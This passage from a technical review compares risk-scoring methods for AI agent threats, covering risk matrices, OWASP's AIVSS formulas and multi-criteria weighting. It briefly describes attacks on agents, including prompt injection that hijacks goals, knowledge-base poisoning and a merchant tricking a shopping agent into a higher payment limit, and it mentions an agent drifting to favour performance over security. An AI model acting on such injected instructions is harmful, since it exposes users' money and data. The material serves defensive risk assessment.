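| Third | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
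| Second | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Lowest | Green | Green | Green | Green |

In the MAESTRO matrix, critical and low cells never touch, as weak consistency requires. But the second likelihood column has a critical cell, and the first includes medium and high cells, so the matrix cannot satisfy all three conditions. Because its categories have no numerical limits, nobody can calculate which threats it puts in the wrong order.

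A company may still have good reason to break Cox's rules. They give the lowest priority to any catastrophe in the lowest likelihood category, because its probability could be almost zero. In the six-threat example, the rules would make cascading failure green, even though it has an expected loss of $288,000 a year and could ruin a company with $15 million in reserves. MAESTRO gives a critical but unlikely threat a high priority, which makes more sense for a company worried about survival. However, such a matrix mixes expected loss with worst-case thinking, and its users cannot tell how much weight each has.

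### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox showed that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that frequent threats tend to be mild and severe ones rare. The six-threat example fits this pattern, with a rank correlation of −0.94 between frequency and average loss.

Take the two-by-two grid again, and suppose that the likelihood of every threat equals 0.75 minus its severity:

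risk = severity × (0.75 − severity)

Severity and likelihood add up to 0.75, so they cannot both be above 0.5 and no threat is high. A threat is medium if either one is above 0.5, which leaves the other below 0.25. The product is 0.125 when the two values are exactly 0.5 and 0.25, and it falls to zero as the larger value rises to 0.75. Every medium threat therefore has a product below 0.125.

Low threats have severities from 0.25 to 0.5. The product of their likelihood and severity rises from 0.125 at either end of that range to about 0.141 in the middle. Every threat that the matrix labels low is therefore riskier than every threat it labels medium.

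If severities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.75, a third of the threats are low and two thirds are medium. Four in nine random pairs have different labels, and the matrix ranks all of those pairs in the wrong order. Even if a coin toss settles pairs with the same label, the matrix orders only about 28% of all pairs correctly, compared with 50% for tossing a coin every time.

Talbot (2023), a risk management writer who also sells risk assessment software, replies in *Yet another article about risk matrices* that organizations rarely use grids this small. He also argues that negative correlation is difficult for every method of risk assessment. His first point has some merit, because a 4 × 4 grid with boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and multiplied scores would put these threats in the right order, with a score of 4 for the riskier group and 3 for the other.

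The larger grid still misranks threats, but in different cases. If likelihood equals 0.875 minus severity, a threat with a severity of 0.1 scores 1 × 4 = 4 and one with a severity of 0.2 scores 1 × 3 = 3, although the second has the larger product (0.135 versus 0.0775). Under this relationship, the 4 × 4 grid orders about 58% of random pairs correctly, slightly more than the 50% expected from chance.

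Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu looked for the problem in real data in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015). They used Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 to place 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood on a matrix. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, which suited Cox's argument. Range compression was severe. The riskiest infection in the low category carried 1,000 times as much risk as the least risky infection in that category.

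The infections, however, showed no reversal between low and medium. The researchers found one only after fitting a curve to the data and generating four more points from it. Two of these points were rated medium with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus rated low had an estimated risk of 10. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope for these data, and that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. One set of 12 infections is little evidence of how often reversals occur elsewhere, especially since safety measures had already removed the worst risks from the blood supply.

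### Matrices in the oil industry

The broadest evidence on matrices in use comes from oil and gas. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They kept those from 2000 onward that recommended matrices as best practice and showed one in use, then removed repeated examples. All 30 remaining papers broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight, the matrix was laid out so that a threat in a yellow cell could have a larger expected loss than the threats in red cells.

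Category names had no standard meaning across the papers. "Frequent" meant more than once a year in one paper and more than once in ten years in another. About 97% of the papers defined at least some categories only in words.

Thomas and colleagues also found that a ranking can depend on the direction of the scale. Most of the papers gave the highest number to the worst category, but five gave it the lowest. The researchers tried both on a published drilling example with three possible outcomes:

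| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

Renumbering the categories moves a blowout from last place to first, although the categories themselves and the facts stay the same. The ranking of the six agent threats also depends on the numbering. If 1 is the worst category and the lowest score ranks first, runaway spending and cascading failure move from joint last to joint first, with scores of 5. Data leaks and compromised tools follow with 6, then payment fraud with 8 and mistaken deletion with 9.

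The width of the categories also affects the ranking. In one test, Thomas and colleagues made the upper limit of each middle probability category a fixed multiple of its lower limit. Loss of well control ranked first when the multiple was 2.15 and last when it was 2.2.

They also measured distortion with a "lie factor", which divides the percentage change in a quantity by the percentage change in its score. A $3 million loss is 380% larger than a $625,000 loss, but its score is only 33% higher (4 instead of 3), so the lie factor is about 11. All nine papers with enough data to calculate it had a lie factor above 1 on at least one axis, and the highest was 5,935. This measure is somewhat unfair to matrices with tenfold steps, which compress the scale on purpose so that small and huge risks fit on one page. The compression misleads mainly when someone treats the scores as amounts.

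People may also avoid the extreme categories. In six papers with more than 15 outcomes each, 83% of the probability scores and 52% of the consequence scores were in the middle of the scale. An even spread over five categories would put 60% in the middle three, so only the probability scores show evidence of clustering. Talbot thinks that clustering reflects reality, because companies have already dealt with frequent disasters and do not record rare, minor events. That is plausible, but *Risk matrix input data biases*, a statistical study of matrices produced in industry, found evidence that people also push likelihoods toward the center and exaggerate consequences.

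Thomas and colleagues studied published examples, so their results show how people design matrices but don't measure how much money bad rankings cost. They knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. But they accepted that a matrix may be better than nothing, since any method that makes people discuss risks will help.

### How people read a matrix

A matrix also has to communicate a ranking to people who did not produce it. In the first of the two flood-risk experiments by Sutherland and colleagues, members of the public answered 18 questions comparing risks, using either a matrix or a short text. People with a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers and people with the text averaged 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with a matrix whose cells grew larger toward the high-risk corner averaged 7.75, a small but statistically significant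 improvement over the text.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, tested the labels on the axes. Each category represented values five times as large as the one before. Some participants saw the categories numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The first group scored 7.6 on average and the second scored 10.4. The improvement remained when the researchers left out questions that participants could answer by reading numbers off the new axis.

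*Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu about this research, reports 11 correct answers out of 18 for the fully redesigned matrix and 7 for the usual design. The labels account for almost all of the gain. With multiplying labels and explanations on the axes, people averaged 10.9 correct answers on a standard matrix and 11.1 on the one with growing cells. The UK's 2020 National Risk Register used a matrix of the new shape.

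Even with the best design, participants got about seven of 18 answers wrong. They were members of the public, most had no experience with matrices, and they compared only one or two risks at a time. Risk managers might do better, although they would also have more threats to compare.

Color can create a different error. According to the leaflet, people preferred to move a risk from one color to another, and the most numerate people showed this bias most strongly. Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend leaving color out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

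Preferring controls that move a threat across a category boundary can waste money even if the matrix has no colors. In the six-threat example, the $5,000 control against runaway spending cuts looping incidents from 50 a year to 5 and saves $270,000, but lowers the score only from 5 to 4. Reducing the average loss per payment fraud from $105,000 to $95,000 would save only $12,000 a year but lower the score from 12 to 8. Making cascades rarer would not lower their score, because cascades are already in the lowest likelihood category.

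### What better design can repair

The main argument for matrices is practical. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, values them because they produce results quickly in a workshop, keep the discussion on track and show many risks in one picture. Rating 20 threats takes 40 choices of category, whereas a simulation needs ranges for the frequency and loss of each threat. Talbot also points out that if a risk is among the ten most serious, it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth. He sees the matrix as one of several inputs, and would choose controls later, taking costs and benefits into account. A company that works this way avoids the mistake of paying for lower scores, but the scores still influence which threats it examines further.

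Official advice often treats matrices as a fallback. The New Zealand government's *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation* (Digital.govt.nz) tells organizations to use their approved quantitative methods if they have any. Otherwise, it recommends matrices, as long as the organization defines what each category means.

Clear definitions would have prevented the confusion over "frequent" in the oil industry, but they may not be enough to make people agree. Talbot expects independent teams to reach similar rankings if both the risks and the categories are well defined, but he gives no test of this. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that assessors could rate the same hazard in public leisure activities vastly differently. The differences remained large even after long reflection, and Ball and Watt traced them to people's beliefs and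 worldviews. Numerical limits might reduce disagreement over a threat like runaway spending, which the company can count, but people would still have to guess the right category for cascading failure.

Logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, fix more of a risk matrix's problems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives examples of logarithmic categories, including one to ten deaths or the equivalent in injuries. If both axes use tenfold steps, a company can add the category numbers instead of multiplying them, as 80,000 Hours does with its logarithmic scores.

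Adding the numbers in the six-threat example gives data leaks and compromised tools a score of 7 and the other four threats a score of 6. Payment fraud no longer outranks threats with larger expected losses, and reversing the direction of the scale doesn't change the ranking. Talbot added the numbers in his 2017 example but thought multiplying them would work just as well for setting priorities. By 2023 he was calling multiplication a flaw that organizations could easily fix.

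Adding does not remove every error. If all the categories are tenfold ranges, a score of 6 means an expected loss between $10,000 and $1 million, and a score of 7 means between $100,000 and $10 million. Because these ranges overlap, a threat with a 6 can be worse than one with a 7. Scores two points apart are always in the right order unless a threat falls in a category with no upper or lower limit. A small change can also move a threat across a boundary. For example, raising the average payment fraud from $95,000 to $105,000 again lifts it into a tie for first place.

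The four-way tie at 6 also hides differences in expected loss, which ranges from $114,000 for payment fraud to $300,000 for runaway spending. Coarse scores suit cascades, whose frequency is poorly known, but for runaway spending they discard information the company already has in its bills.

Matrix ratings also can't be added up to give a total. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard's warning that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. If an analyst split runaway spending into ten kinds of loop with five incidents a year each, every kind would score 4 × 1 = 4 on the multiplied scale, one point less than before. The matrix would then show ten minor threats, although the company would still lose $300,000 a year.

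## Scores that multiply or average ratings

Some scoring systems for agent threats combine several ratings into one number instead of using a risk matrix. They can use more ratings than the matrix's two, and the result looks more precise than a colored cell. But the ratings usually show only the order of threats, not how much worse one is than another, so the choice of arithmetic can decide which threat ranks first.

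### Three ratings multiplied

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, assessed an LLM agent they had built to monitor a computer network. The agent captures traffic, looks for attacks and performance problems, and suggests or carries out a response. They rated ten threats to it as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on likelihood, impact and exploitability, and then multiplied the ratings:

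risk = likelihood × impact × exploitability

The last column of this table leaves exploitability out:

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Exploitability | Published score (of 27) | Likelihood × impact (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 9 |
| Chain-of-thought manipulation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 9 |
| Planning and reasoning exploitation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 9 |
| Multi-agent exploitation | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
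| Input-induced behavior manipulation | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Memory and context manipulation | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Critical system interaction | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Supply chain compromise | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Goal manipulation | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Knowledge base poisoning | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Goal manipulation and knowledge base poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in the agent's reference material, tie for last place, scoring 9 out of 27. Leaving exploitability out of the score moves them into a tie for first, with 9 out of 9. It also drops multi-agent exploitation from joint second to joint last. Nine of the ten threats have the same impact rating, so likelihood and exploitability determine almost all of the ranking.

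A single low rating also reduces a product more than it reduces an average. Ratings of 3, 3 and 1 produce a third of the highest possible product, but their average of 2.33 is 78% of the highest possible average. If Zambare and colleagues had averaged, goal manipulation and knowledge base poisoning, which have these ratings, would have tied with the four threats that now score 12. Multiplying with the three levels coded as 1, 2 and 5 would have put the two threats ahead of those four, 25 to 20.

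The scores are also hard to translate into priorities. In made-up examples, Zambare and colleagues describe a score of 8 as deserving moderate attention and a score of 9 as high priority. Since the lowest score in their table is 9, all ten threats are high priority by that standard.

A test of the top-ranked threat, resource exhaustion, replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets per second. The agent's dashboard, which normally updated every 7 to 8 seconds, fell behind. This shows that resource exhaustion can disrupt the agent, but the test does not measure how often that would happen or how the threat compares with goal manipulation.

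### Counting likelihood twice

Whether exploitability belongs in the product depends on what likelihood means. Zambare and colleagues define likelihood as the approximate probability that a threat occurs. Exploitability covers the system's exposure, the access an attacker needs and the complexity of the attack. These factors also affect how often an attack succeeds, so the likelihood rating may already account for them.

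Multiplying likelihood by success rate counts the success rate twice if likelihood already means the number of successful attacks. For example, if attackers try one attack 10 times a year with a 20% success rate and another 100 times a year with a 2% success rate, each succeeds twice a year. Multiplying those two successes by the success rate again gives the first attack a score of 0.4 and the second 0.04, although both succeed equally often. Multiplying is correct if likelihood means the number of attempts, as in FAIR, which separates attempts from susceptibility.

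Across the ten threats, likelihood and exploitability have a weak negative correlation of −0.32, which suggests that the researchers rated them as two different things. The ratings may differ because some of the threats do not need an attacker. For example, the researchers' description of goal manipulation includes an agent that drifts toward favoring performance over security. A low exploitability rating lowers the score of such a failure even though it can happen without an attacker.

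A different overlap may be more serious. Zambare and colleagues say they set all three ratings by how far a threat could interfere with the agent's critical abilities, so severity may have influenced the likelihood and exploitability ratings as well as the impact rating.

### How AIVSS scores an agent risk

OWASP's AIVSS builds on the older Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst answers questions such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how much damage the flaw could do. As OWASP explains, experts have assigned scores to groups of similar answers, and a calculator finds the flaw's group and subtracts a little from the group's score if the flaw is milder than the worst in that group.

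AIVSS combines the CVSS score with an agent score, both on a scale from 0 to 10. The agent score is the sum of ten factors, each rated 0 if absent, 0.5 if partly present and 1 if fully present. The factors include how far the agent acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it remembers earlier sessions, whether it works with other agents, and how hard its decisions are to trace.

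Version 0.5 averages the two scores:

AIVSS 0.5 = (CVSS + agent score) / 2 × 0.97

The 0.97 is a threat multiplier for attacks that researchers have shown to work but that may not yet be in wide use. The multiplier rises to 1 for attacks already under way.

Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced a new version on March 19, 2026, and OWASP does not appear to have published a later one. Version 0.8 starts from the CVSS score and adds a share of the gap between that score and 10:

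AIVSS 0.8 = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (agent score / 10) × 0.97] × mitigation factor

The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP sets it to 1 in all its examples.

In both versions OWASP scored the same ten risks, using one attack or failure scenario for each. The numbers in parentheses are ranks:

| Risk | CVSS, 0.5 | Agent score, 0.5 | AIVSS 0.5 | CVSS, 0.8 | Agent score, 0.8 | AIVSS 0.8 |
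|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8.5 | 8.7 High (1) | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 Critical (2) |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.6 High (2) | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 Critical (3=) |
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 High (3) | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 Critical (1) |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.1 High (4) | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 Critical (5) |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 5.5 | 6.3 Medium (5) | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 Critical (6) |
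| Insecure interaction with critical systems | 6.9 | 5.0 | 5.8 Medium (6) | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 Critical (7) |
| Memory and context manipulation | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.7 Medium (7) | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 High (8) |
| Supply chain risk | 9.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 Medium (8) | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 Critical (3=) |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 Medium (9) | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 High (9) |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | 2.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 Low (10) | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 High (10) |

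Neither formula includes the number of events per year or the loss in dollars. The threat multiplier reflects whether an attack exists, but OWASP uses 0.97 for all ten risks, so the multiplier does not distinguish between them.

### The rise of supply chain risk

Supply chain risk changes most, from eighth place (Medium) to joint third (Critical). The scenario is nearly the same in both versions. A state-backed attacker contributes malicious code to an open-source library for agents, and the code takes over any machine that starts an agent using the library.

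Both the formula and the agent score changed between versions. Their effects can be separated by putting each version's published inputs into the other version's formula. These are the results for supply chain risk, two of them recalculated and two published by OWASP:

| | Version 0.5 formula | Version 0.8 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Version 0.5 inputs | 5.0, eighth (published) | 9.4, joint third (recalculated) |
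| Version 0.8 inputs | 7.7, fourth (recalculated) | 9.7, joint third (published) |

With the old inputs, the new formula raises the supply chain risk's score by 4.4 points, so the formula alone can explain most of the 4.7-point rise. It also puts the risk level with orchestration in third place. The new inputs would also have had a large effect with the old formula, lifting the risk to fourth. By contrast, orchestration's rise from third to first depends on new inputs. In version 0.8, OWASP assumes that an attacker needs fewer privileges and can do more damage, which raises the CVSS score from 8.3 to 9.4.

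A low agent score can lower the overall score in version 0.5 but not in version 0.8. Version 0.5 averages the two scores, so a CVSS score of 9.3 and an agent score of 1.0 produce a Medium rating. In version 0.8, the agent score can only add to the CVSS score, and the result can fall below the CVSS score only if the company has controls in place. Supply chain risk can gain at most 0.7 points, so raising its agent score from 1.0 to 6.5 adds less than 0.4.

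OWASP also changed how it describes the agent's role. Version 0.5 describes the agent as the victim of an ordinary software attack that the agent's abilities do little to worsen. Version 0.8 gives the maximum score for autonomy, tools, identity and several other factors, partly because the attacker inherits the agent's access and the library may affect many agents. Both descriptions are reasonable, but a Medium rating is hard to defend because a company whose machines have been taken over suffers much of the damage no matter how passive the agent was.

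### Why the developers chose these formulas

OWASP chose a plain average for version 0.5 because it considered the technical flaw and the agent around it equally important. The average is easy to check, stays between 0 and 10, and avoids complicated weights. OWASP used three levels for each factor so that different assessors would be more likely to agree.

For version 0.8, OWASP argues that an agent's abilities multiply the harm from a flaw. Its example is a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 that lets an attacker send commands to a database. This is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but much worse in an agent that can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor. Under the new formula, an agent score of 5 is enough to raise this flaw from High to Critical.

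The argument is sound, but the formula does not multiply harm in this way. A true multiplier would add more to a severe flaw than to a mild one. Here the ceiling of 10 produces the opposite effect. Tool misuse, with a CVSS score of 9.4, gains only 0.5 points from a very high agent score, while goal manipulation starts at 2.1 and gains 5.0. What the formula multiplies is the remaining gap:

10 − AIVSS = (10 − CVSS) × (1 − 0.97 × agent score / 10)

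An agent score of 6.5 closes 63% of the gap, whether the gap is 0.7 points or 7.9.

In extreme cases, both versions give a harmless flaw about the same score as a devastating one. A flaw with a CVSS score of 0 in an agent with the highest possible agent score, and a flaw with a CVSS score of 10 in a system with none of the ten factors, both score 4.9 (Medium) in version 0.5. In version 0.8, they score 9.7 and 10.0, which are both Critical. An assessor would probably notice that the first flaw was harmless, but an automated dashboard might rank it by its score alone.

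When most of a score comes from the agent, OWASP recommends limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of only patching the flaw. Applying this advice requires looking at the flaw's and the agent's contributions separately, because the final score alone does not show which is larger.

The mitigation factor is less well founded. OWASP set its lowest value at 0.67 by consensus, as a provisional figure to revise once companies report how well their controls work. It reasons that no control can remove all of the risk from an unpredictable agent. This avoids the flaw in MAESTRO's scoring guide, where a complete control brings any threat's score to zero, but the ranking can now depend on a one-third reduction that nobody has measured. For example, strong controls reduce orchestration exploitation from 10.0 to 6.7, below goal manipulation with no controls at 7.1.

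### Almost everything is critical

Version 0.8 sorts the ten risks into two bands, with seven Critical and three High. Version 0.5 sorted them into three, with four High, five Medium and one Low. The CVSS scores in version 0.8 span 7.3 points, but the final scores span 2.9. Cox described this range compression in risk matrices, but here it occurs in a system that reports scores to one decimal place.

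Higher agent scores contribute to the compression, as their average rose from 5.55 in version 0.5 to 7.65 in version 0.8. With the old inputs, the new formula would have made five risks Critical, four High and one Medium.

OWASP tells users to give risks in the same score band equal priority, so a 9.4 and a 9.7 rank the same. Under this rule, seven of the ten risks tie for first place. A gap of the same size does affect priority when it crosses a band boundary, so memory manipulation, at 8.9, ranks below interaction with critical systems, at 9.2. Raising a single factor for memory manipulation from partial to full would lift its score to 9.1 and put both risks in the same band. OWASP is developing decision trees to help companies choose a response.

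The order within the bands adds little to the CVSS order. In OWASP's ten examples, only cascading failures and identity impersonation swap places, although OWASP says the new formula can greatly reshuffle the CVSS order. The formula also separates tool misuse from orchestration, which have the same CVSS score, and rounding creates a tie between supply chain risk and access control.

Even the one swap in rank depends on the numbers assigned to ordinal ratings. Cascading failures have four partial factors and identity impersonation has one, so if a partial factor counted as 0.4 instead of 0.5, identity impersonation would score 9.3 and cascading failures 9.2, the same order as in CVSS.

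### Scores adjusted to match a ranking

A score is more informative if the people who set its inputs do not know the intended ranking. OWASP states that the agent scores in version 0.5 were "adjusted to align with the specified risk ranking". The document begins with a ranked list of the ten risks, and the final scores reproduce that order except for two swaps of adjacent risks. This agreement is not evidence that either the ranking or the formula is right, because the scores were adjusted to produce it.

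The published arithmetic also contains errors. Seven of the ten agent scores are higher than the sum of their listed factors. For tool misuse, the ten factors add up to 7.0, but the document gives 8.5. The other six scores are each 0.5 too high. These differences may be left over from the adjustment or may be simple mistakes. Correcting the scores leaves the order unchanged but lowers orchestration exploitation to 6.9 and cascading failures to 6.8, which moves both from High to Medium.

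Supply chain risk also has conflicting scores, with an agent score of 1.0 and a final score of 5.0 in the scoring table but 2.0 and 5.5 in a later explanation. It would rank eighth either way. In version 0.8, the factors add up correctly for all ten risks.

### Goal manipulation, first or tenth

Both versions of AIVSS put goal manipulation last, but OWASP's Top 10 for agentic applications puts goal hijack first. These are largely the same risk. In an appendix to version 0.8, OWASP maps goal hijack mainly to goal and instruction manipulation and says the Top 10 is largely based on the AIVSS risk categories. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present the Top 10 and OWASP's scoring work as parts of a shared language. A company using both documents could rank the same threat first or last, depending on which one it followed.

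The low score comes mostly from the scenario OWASP chose. In it, an attacker uses sophisticated prompt injection to gradually shift the goal of a long-running assistant, which starts giving inaccurate answers. OWASP rates the attack as complex and its effects on confidentiality and integrity as low, with no effect on other systems, which gives a CVSS score of 2.1. In version 0.8, the assistant also scores zero for tools.

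OWASP's scenario for tool misuse also begins with malicious instructions, but the agent in this scenario can generate code and reach internal systems, which it infects. The scenario has a CVSS score of 9.4. A prompt injection that leads to a severe attack therefore counts as tool misuse, and only a mild case remains under goal manipulation.

Version 0.5 describes much worse cases of goal manipulation, such as an agent that hands over password hashes and another that skips a waiting period meant to protect a customer's account. It also notes that very simple manipulation sometimes works and that an attacker can hide the instructions in a web page. If the goal manipulation scenario had tool misuse's CVSS score of 9.4 and the agent scores stayed as published, goal manipulation would rank fifth in version 0.5, with a score of 6.5, and third in version 0.8, with 9.8. The choice of example affects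 goal manipulation's rank more than the choice of formula does.

In a December 2025 survey, experts who worked on AIVSS also ranked the risks in a different order from its scores. They ranked access control violation as the most severe, closely followed by insecure interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation. Interaction with critical systems is only seventh by AIVSS 0.8 score. Cascading failures ranked lower in the survey, apparently in part because respondents saw them as the result of other failures.

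OWASP reports that the average ratings differed by at most 31% of the full scale, and it takes this as support for treating the risks as closely connected. Disagreement among the contributors could also explain the result, since averaging opposing opinions pulls every risk's rating toward the middle. OWASP also calls the survey an external validation signal, but contributors to a framework are not independent judges of it.

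### Scoring 48 payment threats

Researchers have begun to use AIVSS to choose which threats to investigate. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, studied Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The protocol relies on mandates, digitally signed records of what the user has authorized. A signature protects a mandate from later changes, but not from an attacker who influences what the agent writes in it before it is signed.

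The researchers identified 48 threats and scored them for five ways of setting up the agents and their tools. Eight threats reached the High band in at least one setup, and the researchers demonstrated attacks covering all eight. In one attack, a user wants a camera for no more than $50. The merchant claims in its terms that checkout may need up to $80, the agent requests that limit, and the user approves it. The merchant then charges $80.

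The study covers a version of the protocol released in April 2026, after AIVSS 0.8 came out, but it uses the averaging formula from version 0.5. Aviv and colleagues work through the scoring of two threats step by step. The last column in this table is a recalculation that applies the newer formula to both and keeps the ratings from the study:

| Threat | CVSS | Agent score | Published score | Version 0.8 formula |
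|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the agent's information before signing | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 High | 9.4 Critical |
| Mandate replay, single-agent setup | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 Medium | 9.3 Critical |
| Mandate replay, multi-agent setup | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 Medium | 9.4 Critical |

Mandate replay reuses a valid authorization for a payment the user did not approve. It narrowly missed the High band, so it was not one of the eight threats the researchers demonstrated. The newer formula would rate it Critical and, in the multi-agent setup, tie it with the threat in the camera attack, so at least one more threat would have been worth demonstrating.

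One researcher assigned the original ratings. Aviv and colleagues then asked eight other experts to each rate 15 threats from a sample of 25. The experts filled in the CVSS and agent factors but didn't calculate a score. Their ratings gave the same severity band as the original ratings in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.98).

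This is good evidence that people with the same instructions reach similar bands. But people can agree on bands more easily than on ratings, because changing one factor by half a point moves the averaged score by only 0.24. The experts also all used the same formula, so their agreement does not help a company choose between formulas.

Aviv and colleagues' ratings may have been more consistent than OWASP's own because their instructions were clear. They gave points for self-modification only if an agent could change its own code, prompt, settings or policy while running. In version 0.8, OWASP reserves full marks for self-modification for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or can generate and run code. Yet it gives full marks to the assistant in the goal manipulation scenario because the assistant's goals shift during the attack. Without that point, goal manipulation would score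 6.3 instead of 7.1 and fall from High to Medium.

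## Weighing several criteria at once

The averaging formula in AIVSS 0.5 gives a software flaw and the agent around it equal weight for every company that uses it. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for ranking options on several criteria, with weights that the decision makers choose themselves. To rank threats this way, an analyst goes through five steps:

1. Choose the criteria, such as expected loss and largest possible loss.
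2. Convert each criterion to a common scale, often from 0 to 1.
3. Give each criterion a weight.
4. Combine the scaled values into a score or an order.
5. Change the weights and estimates to see whether the order holds.

### The weighted sum

The simplest method multiplies each scaled value v by its weight w and adds the results:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights add up to 1. Suppose the company in the six-threat example uses expected loss and largest loss as its criteria and weights them equally. It gives the lowest value on each criterion 0 and the highest 1, and places the others in proportion:

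scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The compromised tool's expected loss becomes (336,000 − 114,000) / (390,000 − 114,000) = 0.80. These are the results for all six threats:

| Threat | Expected loss, scaled | Largest loss, scaled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading failure across linked agents | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Data leak through prompt injection | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
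| Compromised third-party tool | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Runaway spending by a looping agent | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Mistaken deletion of production data | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Payment fraud through a hijacked agent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In a weighted sum, a high value on one criterion makes up for a low value on another. The data leak ranks second even though its largest loss is close to the bottom of the scale. Payment fraud scores zero because its expected loss is the lowest and its largest loss is almost the lowest, although it still costs the company $114,000 a year.

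Expected loss and largest loss also overlap. The $100 million cascades account for $160,000 of the cascade's $288,000 expected loss, and they count again under largest loss. A company that fears ruin may want this extra emphasis. But if it added loss removed per dollar as a third criterion, expected loss would count twice, because that ratio is calculated from it.

### Why a weight depends on its range

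Equal weights imply an exchange rate between the criteria. Here, half of the score covers a range of $276,000 a year in expected loss, and the other half covers a range of almost $100 million in largest loss. Adding $1 million to a threat's largest loss therefore raises its score only as much as adding $2,760 a year to its expected loss. Someone who calls the two criteria equally important probably doesn't have that exchange rate in mind.

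The exchange rate changes whenever the range does. Suppose the company disconnects its agents from one another and takes cascading failure off the list. The highest remaining loss is then the compromised tool's $10 million, so the company rescales that criterion:

| Threat | Score with the cascade listed | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised third-party tool | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Data leak through prompt injection | 0.51 | 0.60 |
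| Mistaken deletion of production data | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Runaway spending by a looping agent | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Payment fraud through a hijacked agent | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The compromised tool overtakes the data leak, and mistaken deletion overtakes runaway spending, even though nothing about these four threats has changed. When two options change places because a third was added or removed, it is called rank reversal. It happens here because $1 million of largest loss now counts ten times as much as before, the same as $27,600 a year of expected loss.

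In swing weighting, the analyst deals with this by asking the company's managers about the ranges directly. The managers imagine a threat with the lowest value on both criteria, then say whether it would be worse to raise its expected loss from $114,000 to $390,000 a year or its largest loss from $6,000 to $100 million. They give the worse change 100 points and rate the other against it. If they give 100 points to the largest loss and 25 to expected loss, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The compromised tool then scores 0.24 and the data leak 0.22.

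Without the cascade, the managers judge a smaller change, from $6,000 to $10 million. If they consider every million equally serious, they give this change about 10 points instead of 100 and still give expected loss 25. The new weights are 0.29 and 0.71 respectively, and the remaining five threats keep their order.

Another remedy is to fix the endpoints of each scale in advance. A company with $15 million in reserves might scale largest loss from zero to $15 million, treating anything higher as equally ruinous, and expected loss from zero to $500,000. With equal weights, the cascade scores 0.79, the compromised tool 0.67 and the data leak 0.46, and removing the cascade does not change the other scores. But the analyst must justify the endpoints, because they affect the order too. On these scales, mistaken deletion ranks above runaway spending even with the cascade on the list.

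### Pairwise comparison in the AHP

Many people find it hard to state weights as numbers. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, derives them from comparisons of two criteria at a time. A 1 means that two criteria are equally important, and a 9 means that one is extremely more important than the other. The reverse comparison gets the reciprocal. A company comparing three criteria might produce this matrix:

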